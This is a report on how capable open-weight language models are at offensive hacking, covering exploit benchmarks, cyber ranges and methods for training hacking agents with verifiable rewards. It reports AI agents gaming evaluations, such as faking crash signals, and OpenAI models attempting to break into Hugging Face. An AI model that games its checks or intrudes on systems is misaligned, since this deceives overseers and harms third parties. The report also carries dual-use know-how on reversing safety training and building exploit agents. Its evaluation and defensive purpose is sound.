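# Offensive cyber capability in open-weight language models, and whether independent teams can reach the frontier

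## Open-weight models and offensive cyber capability

Open-weight language models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and use those attacks to break into other people's computers and networks. It was long scarce, because few people had the skill and the best-equipped of them worked for states or large companies. Language models began to acquire it to a substantial degree in 2025. The strongest have been closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models have trailed them by some months. How capable open-weight models can become, and who can improve them, matters to anyone who defends a network, because nobody can supervise or recall a model once people have downloaded it.

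### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output, and that training on many examples sets their values. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. They usually cannot repeat the training, however, because most developers who publish weights do not release the training data or code. Such models are therefore called "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source".

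A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model, filter requests and answers, refuse particular requests, ban accounts, fix a safeguard after someone finds a hole in it, and withdraw the model altogether. These controls work only because users have to go through the developer to use the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these controls, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Published weights still include the model's training to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

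Removing an open-weight model from a hosting site helps only a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, points out that casual users may then struggle to find the model, but determined ones get a copy elsewhere. Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could stop it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes release as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but can never reverse that decision.

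Users also get round the safeguards of closed models, so the contrast with open-weight models is less sharp than it may seem. Having a model's weights also doesn't mean an attacker can use them well. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that, at the frontier, the added risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. These barriers may offer little protection when an attacker wants only to run a model and can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one very long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own list prices.

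Openness also has benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its internals, which an outside customer of a closed model cannot do.

### How a model gets its skills

Developers build a leading model in stages. During pre-training, they train the model on a very large body of text and code, adjusting its weights so that it gains broad knowledge. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

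Post-training is further training of an existing model to give it particular skills or behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good results and penalises bad ones. If a program can check the result, such as whether code runs, no human has to judge it. Training on another model's outputs, usually a stronger model's, is called distillation. Post-training takes a lot of skilled labour but much less computing than pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, and from giving models more computing time on each problem, rather than from making models larger. This shift is the main reason to ask what small teams can do.

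A trained model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when it works through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. To do this it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), which is the software that gives it tools, memory and limits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, from tests the AI company Anthropic ran on its own model. The agent read a program's source code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated this until it either reported a flaw or concluded that there was none.

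The harness can greatly affect what an agent achieves. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, attributes the sharp gains of late 2025 to better reasoning, better-curated training data and better tools around the model. Scores in this field therefore reflect both the model and its harness.

### From a flaw to an intrusion

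Suppose a library runs a program that prints name badges for visitors. The programmer set aside room for thirty letters but forgot to make the program check that the name fits. Someone could find this vulnerability by noticing the missing check, then trigger it by entering a name long enough to crash the program. That name is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real, but it may not let an attacker do anything more than crash the program.

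An exploit is an input or program that uses the same flaw to get something an attacker wants, such as control of the badge computer. That computer may be able to reach the loan records and the staff accounts, and an intruder who controls it will then look for a way into other machines on the network.

Turning a crash into an exploit is often the hard step. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a test with four stages: reproducing the crash, reading and writing the program's memory at will, taking control of the order in which its instructions run, and running any code the attacker chooses. Many real flaws never get past the first stage. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but Carlini and colleagues judged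 that it would be challenging to turn into a working exploit. When Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, the main concern was that the model could build the pieces of an exploit and join them into a complete attack, more than that it could find flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Moving through a network requires a different kind of competence, because a model could write each command correctly and still get lost. Irregular names three things that agents found difficult in late 2025: keeping to a plan over thousands of interactions, remembering what they had learned about the network, and recovering from dead ends.

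Security people also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. Anthropic describes a zero-day as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, so no fix exists. An N-day has been publicly disclosed, but many users have not yet installed the fix, and attackers can work from the published information. Each disclosed flaw normally gets a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record in a shared catalogue. Professionals use these records to make sure they are discussing the same issue, according to OpenSSF's glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations ideally publish the record as part of the first public disclosure.

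The distinction affects how much a result proves. A model that reproduces an old CVE may be repeating its training data, whereas a true zero-day cannot have been in that data. A third, artificial kind of target is the capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), in which the organisers hide a piece of text (the "flag") inside a deliberately weak system and the player has to break in to retrieve it. CTFs are convenient because anyone can check the answer, but most test one skill at a time.

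### Why defenders need the same skills

Everything up to the exploit is also ordinary defensive work. A software maintainer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and a proof of concept shows that the flaw is real and, later, that the repair holds. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission, which takes the full set of skills, including moving through the network. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If that is right, no developer can build a model that is excellent at securing software but poor at attacking it just by leaving out explicit training in hacking.

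Blunt restrictions therefore also hinder defenders, because a service that refuses every question about vulnerabilities turns away the people who repair them. Defenders have reason to want open-weight models in particular, since they can inspect them and run them on their own infrastructure during an incident. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and that Hugging Face used open-weight models in fending them off.

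Language models may not help attackers and defenders equally. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, tools that throw many random inputs at a program to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Anthropic expects language models to go the same way eventually, but concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. That is because finding vulnerabilities faster does not speed up repairs, which depend on people checking reports, writing fixes and installing them. When Anthropic published its figures, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

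### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Concern about open-weight models in particular took hold in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with public weights that came close to leading closed models on several tests. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cited R1's score of over 90% on a test of offensive cyber knowledge from MITRE, an American research organisation. The test was multiple-choice, so it measured the model's knowledge of hacking but gave little evidence of its ability to carry out attacks.

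Evidence of practical skill came later that year, from closed models. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 but succeeded about 60% of the time by late autumn. In November Anthropic disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion campaign it labelled GTG-1002. Humans still chose the targets and made the key decisions, and the model sometimes hallucinated vulnerabilities. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

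On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, although the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model tested that month, among the largest jumps it has observed. By May, a newer version of Mythos had also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that the first version had failed to complete, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear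 all cyberattack*.

Open-weight models improved over the summer. GLM-5.2, released by Z.AI in June, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older, all of which predated the April jump. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which completed the same 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. It never reached the top level in exploit development, which the leading American models reached about half the time. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged that outside the laboratory that month, open-weight models were speeding up the work of expert attackers but could not run a whole campaign when simply told to.

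By November, Z.AI was co-writing a risk framework for open-weight models near the frontier. According to the framework, no one had yet set out risk thresholds specific to such models. So as the year ended, capable open-weight models were already available, but there was no agreed threshold for when a developer should withhold a model's weights.

### Two questions in one

The question of whether independent teams can reach the frontier combines two questions that may well have different answers. The first is whether open-weight models from any developer can match the best closed models of the day. The second is whether a small team can bring them to that level. Here, an independent team is one that has neither a frontier laboratory's computing power nor its own foundation model. It starts from a base checkpoint, an existing model that someone else has paid to pre-train, and works on post-training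 and the harness. Moonshot and Z.AI develop their own foundation models, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 provide evidence on the first question but almost none on the second.

How far a small team can get depends largely on where hacking skill comes from. If it is mostly a by-product of general ability, as Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests, a small team will stay close to the level of the checkpoint it can download and improve mainly when a large company releases a better one. If Irregular's explanation is right, a small team could make more progress on its own, because it can build curated training data and good tools.

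## How hacking ability is measured and what counts as frontier level

The frontier level is the performance of the best existing models on a particular test at a particular time, so any claim that a small team has reached it must name a test and a date. The level rises quickly. In 2025 the best models could reproduce about 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, a widely used benchmark. By the middle of 2026 leading models scored above 80%. On a harder test, ExploitBench, the best model in May 2026 completed 18 of 41 exploits. In September OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 100% on the same test. A team that matched the May result in October would have been well behind the frontier.

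Whether an open-weight model counts as frontier level depends as much on the test as on the date. Kimi K3 is level with a leading closed model on CyberGym but far behind on ExploitBench.

### CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source software, found all the flaws, and the developers have since fixed them. In the main version of the task, an agent receives the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, and it can run the program, look at the result and try again. The typical codebase has over a thousand files and almost 390,000 lines, so much of the work is finding the flawed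 code and working out how to make an input reach it. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

A program then tests the model's input on two builds of the software, one from before the patch and one from after. The input counts only if it crashes the unpatched build but not the patched one. A model's score is the percentage of the 1,507 tasks on which it produces such an input.

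The badge-printing program shows why the check needs both halves. Suppose the programmer fixes it by rejecting names of more than thirty letters. A name of a hundred letters crashes the old version but not the new one, so it reproduces the flaw. A name containing an odd symbol might crash both versions, in which case the agent has found a different flaw. In the original experiments, 759 of the inputs that agents produced crashed the patched version. Wang and colleagues followed these up and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 cases in which the developers' original fix was incomplete.

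A "crash" here means that a sanitizer stopped the program. Wang and colleagues compiled both builds with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop a program with an error report as soon as it does something unsafe with memory. An ordinary copy of the program might keep running after the same error. Sanitizers make scoring reliable and cheap because no person or AI model has to judge the answer. They also limit CyberGym to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. A logic mistake in a website's login page would not set off a sanitizer, so CyberGym has no tasks of that kind. Because each task ends with the crash, a high score is evidence that a model can write proofs of concept, but not that it can write exploits.

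The headline score also depends on how much the agent is told. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code and about 9% when also given a description of the flaw. It did considerably better when it was also given the location of the crash and the patch. A good CyberGym score therefore mainly shows that a model can reproduce a flaw that has already been reported. Wang and colleagues argue that the score is still a reliable proxy for finding new flaws, because GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.1 at reproduction, also found more unknown vulnerabilities (22 against 7) when both models were run on 431 projects. This result supports their claim, but it compares only two models. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor with 920 vulnerabilities, tests discovery directly. The agent has to find the flaw, prove it exists and write the patch, but as in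 CyberGym, it doesn't have to exploit the flaw.

### ExploitBench: from a crash to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym ends. All 41 of its tasks concern bugs in V8, the component that runs websites' code in Chrome and Edge. V8 is one of the best-defended pieces of software in wide use, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit for each of these bugs, even though it has already fixed them. The agent gets the patch and a description, so locating the flaw is easy. The hard part is getting past V8's defences, which Lee and Brumley leave switched on. One is a sandbox that confines an attacker who has corrupted V8's memory to a walled-off part of that memory.

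The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 summarised this test in four stages, but the full version has 16 milestones. Two are for reaching the faulty code and three for triggering the bug. Four more are for gaining control of memory inside the sandbox, and five for reading, writing or mapping memory outside it. The last two are for redirecting the program's instructions and for arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each milestone. For example, it tests whether an agent can read memory by hiding a random number there and checking whether the agent's code returns it. The number changes every time, so an agent cannot pass by reusing an earlier answer.

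Each model had three attempts at each bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. For each kind of milestone, the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model reached at least one milestone of that kind in any attempt. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are predecessors of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

| Furthest stages, May 2026 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
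|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 38 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 13 | 16 |
| Some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Some access to memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program's instructions | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran arbitrary code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models' ranking also changes from row to row. Kimi K2.6 triggered more bugs than GLM-5.1 but never gained any control of memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.5 inside the sandbox but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 would have scored roughly three quarters of Mythos Preview's level on a test that required only a crash, and zero on one that counted only finished exploits.

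More turns would probably not have closed the gap, since the weaker models got stuck at very different points in their turn budgets and did not cluster at the limit. The kind of bug mattered more. Some tasks use a bug in the part of V8 that rewrites code as it runs to make it faster. Such a bug typically produces wrong code without causing a crash, and none of the publicly available models used one to gain control of memory. Mythos Preview completed exploits for several kinds of bug.

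A model that scores perfectly on ExploitBench can still fail at many other exploitation tasks. *ExploitGym* (2026) is a larger collection of 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on a set of recent vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that collects the model's published figures.

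### Narrow tasks and The Last Ones

AISI tests individual skills and whole attacks separately. For individual skills it has a suite of narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and taking compiled programs apart to see how they work. For comparisons over time it uses 70 of them: 18 that a technical person without security training could usually solve, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more. A model gets five attempts at each, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write.)

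AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated the horizon at 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

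Evaluators test whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The range has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to get through it. Its designers built in a route from start to finish. A model's score is usually the average number of steps it completes within 100 million tokens, forty times the allowance for a narrow task.

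The two kinds of test can rank the same model differently. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI points out that a stall has at least two possible causes. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but be unable to sustain a long plan. The number of steps completed isn't enough to distinguish between these causes. AISI also gives the ranges less weight in such comparisons because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks.

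### Kimi K3 on several tests

*Feyospace-v1* (Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a seven-person team that trained its own hacking models, includes a table of CyberGym scores in which Kimi K3 is almost level with Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the most capable American models in July 2026 and found a large gap on both tests they ran.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Closed models |
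|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 82.9% | 83.1% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | about 76% |
| ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

On CyberGym, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is about three vulnerabilities out of 1,507. If the tasks are independent, a score near 83% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the two models are tied. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so its scores are much noisier, but the gap there is far too big to be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 41 tasks only about one time in twenty, and the leading models succeeded on nearly half.

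The simplest explanation for the contrast is that the tests cover different stages of an attack. CyberGym ends at the crash, and most of ExploitBench's milestones lie beyond it. Kimi K3 never reached code execution, so its 32% on ExploitBench must come entirely from earlier milestones. On this explanation, the model is very good at turning a description of a flaw into a crash but much worse at turning a crash into control of the machine.

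The targets also differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the stage of the work. Most programs in CyberGym are less well defended than a modern browser. In May, the publicly available models were already well behind Mythos Preview at triggering bugs in V8, the step before exploiting them. A version of CyberGym built entirely from browser bugs might also have separated Kimi K3 from Mythos Preview.

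CyberGym may make all models look better than they are for two other reasons. Models' scores bunch together near the top of a test because few tasks remain to distinguish them. CyberGym's vulnerabilities are also old and public, so models may have memorised them. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. The difference was not statistically significant for the four models they checked; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, solved 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. But the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025, so models released in the summer of 2026 have probably had the chance to read about all of them, and nobody can repeat the check on those models with the same tasks.

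The joint evaluation included only a selection of tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. It also places models on a combined scale of cyber ability, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten and an increase of about 120 points doubles them. Kimi K3's position on that scale is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on a wider range of tasks. If Kimi K3 is weaker at exploit development than at other cyber tasks, the scale understates its general ability.

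Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers three test suites, and its results are consistent with those of the joint evaluation. Kimi K3 did well on Atomic Tasks, which are short and well defined. It was also the first open-weight model to solve anything on CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. On FrontierCyber, in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real products, it made progress but solved nothing that Irregular could verify.

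For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also released in July, averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench and between 14% and 17% on the easy, medium and hard levels of FrontierCyber. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 59% on CyScenarioBench and had solved 63% of the easy, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard challenges on FrontierCyber, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, which Irregular calls Elite.

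Irregular concludes that Kimi K3 is limited more by its unreliability in sustaining and finishing long operations than by gaps in basic security knowledge. That fits the model's results on The Last Ones, where it got halfway on average and finished once. It fits the ExploitBench results less well. Those tasks are also long, but the model finished none of them, which suggests that it also couldn't carry out some of the techniques they required.

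### Harnesses, budgets and safeguards

A score depends on the harness, the budget and whether the model's safeguards were on. Lee and Brumley tested the effect of the harness by running GPT-5.5 in three set-ups. In a bare harness that was the same for every model, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory inside the sandbox on 13 bugs. It did so on 22 when the harness occasionally reminded it to submit its work or keep going. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, it did so on 20 and also completed an exploit for one bug, which it did not do in the other two set-ups. Codex was also the cheapest of the three, at about $10 per attempt, compared with $51 for the bare harness.

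The same reminders hurt other models' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 bugs to 8, partly because more of its attempts ended early in technical failures, and Mythos Preview's completed exploits fell from 18 to 16. Probably no harness is fair to every model. But a better harness gave GPT-5.5 one finished exploit, while Mythos Preview finished 18 in the bare harness, so the harness explains only a small part of the difference between them.

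Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses and got similar scores, but each harness solved largely different tasks. Together the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice what the best one solved alone. A developer that counts a task as solved if any of several harnesses succeeds will therefore report a much higher score for the same model than one that uses a single harness.

Token budgets have a large effect on results on the ranges. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement takes more money but no extra skill from the person running the model. AISI noted in April that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million token limit. A reported failure therefore usually means that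 the model didn't complete the task within its budget, not that it can't. Newer models also do better on the same budget. At 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

Evaluators have to choose what to limit, and each choice favours some models over others. ExploitGym gave every model two hours. Lee and Brumley observe that some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in that time, so a slow server could make a model look weak. They therefore limit turns instead. But models given the same number of turns can cost very different amounts to run: an attempt cost $204 on average with Mythos Preview and about $5 with Kimi K2.6. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about forty attempts with Kimi K2.6 for each one with Mythos Preview. That would help only if Kimi K2.6 succeeded some of the time, and in May it had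 not come close to succeeding.

The table above compares the models' abilities, and is less informative about what someone with an ordinary account could get out of each model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but customers get the versions with safeguards on. Kimi K3 also has safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The closed models' advantage may therefore be smaller for ordinary users.

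Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Lee and Brumley had to block two tricks in early versions of ExploitBench, one of which was faking the signs of a crash. After each attempt ends, they now search its records for suspicious behaviour. A score that nobody has checked this way may be too high.

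### Zero Energy

By the autumn of 2026, The Last Ones was too easy for the best models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the hardest range AISI had built. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which draws on the technical report, describes three domains, one each for corporate, management and research systems. The defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for malicious activity, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent starts with network access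 but no login details. Its goal is to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research domain's Windows systems.

Unlike The Last Ones, the range was not built with a deliberate route to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target. AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve it.

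GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Some press coverage led with about five hours and $50, which Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

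The models' behaviour impressed AISI as much as their success rate did. The models had an objective but were given no method. They formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The most serious caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting point, without first breaking in through the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but in effect they began as an intruder who already had a foothold. AISI will correct this in the next version. A standard Windows protection for stored login details was also switched off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked any security updates from September 2026 or later. The models' safeguards were off. No human or AI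 defenders were watching, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.

It is hard to say how well the result applies to real companies, because the simulation may be easier to attack than they are in some ways and harder in others. It was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, and AISI acknowledges that such a network is unusual today. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports, that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real corporate networks, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies on their own. AISI regards its figures as a minimum,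 since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. It published results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other laboratories' models later, so there is not yet a Zero Energy comparison with any open-weight model.

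## Training on tasks that a program can check

Developers can also use the programs that score hacking tests to train models. A program that can tell whether an agent has reproduced a flaw can mark thousands of practice attempts overnight without anyone reading them. Few kinds of skilled work allow this. A legal brief, for example, needs a knowledgeable reader, whose time is expensive and who may disagree with other readers. In offensive security, a program can usually check within seconds whether the target crashed or the agent obtained the secret file, even if the attempt took hours.

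Training examples are also plentiful. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, OSS-Fuzz alone supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed flaws, more than exist for any other security task.

### From an old flaw to a training example

A verified execution environment is a resettable copy of real software in which a program checks whether the agent succeeded. To make one from a known vulnerability, a team must recover a version of the software that still has the flaw, install everything that version depends on, and package the result in a container. A container is a sealed-off workspace that can be restored to its original state in moments. The team also needs a task description and a checking program. For crashes, the program usually applies the two-sided check that CyberGym uses.

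For the badge printer, the team would build the last version without a length limit and the first version with one, and write a sentence saying the program mishandles long names. A model gets the flawed version and the sentence. It reads the code, tries some names and looks at the results. When it submits a name, the checking program runs both versions and records a pass or a fail. The team stores the trajectory (the full record of the model's reasoning, actions and tool results), then resets the container for the next attempt. After many attempts at many flaws, the team has a large collection of trajectories, each marked as a pass or a fail.

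### Two ways to learn from the verdict

The simpler method is to throw away the failures and train the model to imitate the successes. Let *S* be the set of trajectories that passed the check. Supervised fine-tuning then looks for the weights θ that achieve

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{\tau \in S} \; \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Here τ is one trajectory, *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token the agent wrote in it, *h*ₜ is everything before that token, including the tool results, and *p* is the probability the model gives to the token. The aim of training is for the model to give as high a probability as possible to what the agent wrote in the successful trajectories. The check affects only which trajectories go into *S*, so a lucky success counts as much as a skilful one, and the model learns nothing from the failures. The agent may be an earlier copy of the same model or a different, stronger model.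 In the second case, the method is a form of distillation.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts throughout training, and the verdict becomes a number called the reward, *R*. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The aim is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; \tau \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ R(\tau) \right]$$

where *x* is a task from the training set *D*. With this reward, the expression is just the model's average success rate on the training tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because a model could attempt each task in countless ways, so the training procedure estimates it from samples. In a common version, which Xiaomi uses, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score equal to its reward minus the group's average:

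$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

The procedure then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from attempts with positive scores and less likely to repeat choices from attempts with negative scores. Suppose two attempts out of ten succeed. The average reward is 0.2, so each success scores 0.8 and each failure −0.2. If all ten fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, however much computing time the attempts used.

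Teams therefore often fine-tune a model first, so that it sometimes succeeds, and then use reinforcement learning. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each step on a model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The model had to start from an ordinary account on a Linux computer and gain root, the account with full control. It passed if it could read a random secret that only root can open. The untrained model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Fine-tuning on the successes of a larger open-weight model raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger closed model, succeeded in every run.

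The trained model failed eight of 120 test runs, which covered 12 scenarios with ten runs each. All eight failures were on the one kind of weakness that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, where the model succeeded in only two of ten runs. One withheld kind is thin evidence, but it suggests that the model became reliable on new examples of familiar weaknesses and much less so on an unfamiliar kind.

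Reinforcement learning is harder to run on large codebases, because a single attempt can take many minutes and use millions of tokens. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed by training a fairly small model only to write a short plan of attack, which a second, unmodified model then carried out. It also gave partial credit for intermediate steps, so that the procedure could rank failed attempts. On 200 CyberGym tasks held out of training, GPT-5.5 solved 77.0% when it could learn from its own earlier attempts at the same task, and 84.5% with the trained planner. Most of this performance still came from GPT-5.5, which is a closed model.

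### Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo

In the summer of 2025, the main shortage was of training environments. Most capture-the-flag competitions take their servers down soon after the event, and the archives that survive are often incomplete. That August, five researchers at Amazon's cloud division published two papers that dealt with the shortage in opposite ways.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated training data without real environments. The team collected 6,188 published write-ups in which contestants explained how they solved a challenge. One language model then played the contestant, and a second simulated the computer by making up a plausible reply to each command. The second model could see the write-up and the flag, and it sometimes gave the first a hint. The team kept 9,464 trajectories in which the first model had found the right flag, and fine-tuned several open-weight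 models on them. The best of these, Qwen3-32B, improved its average score across three CTF benchmarks from 22.0% to 33.4%.

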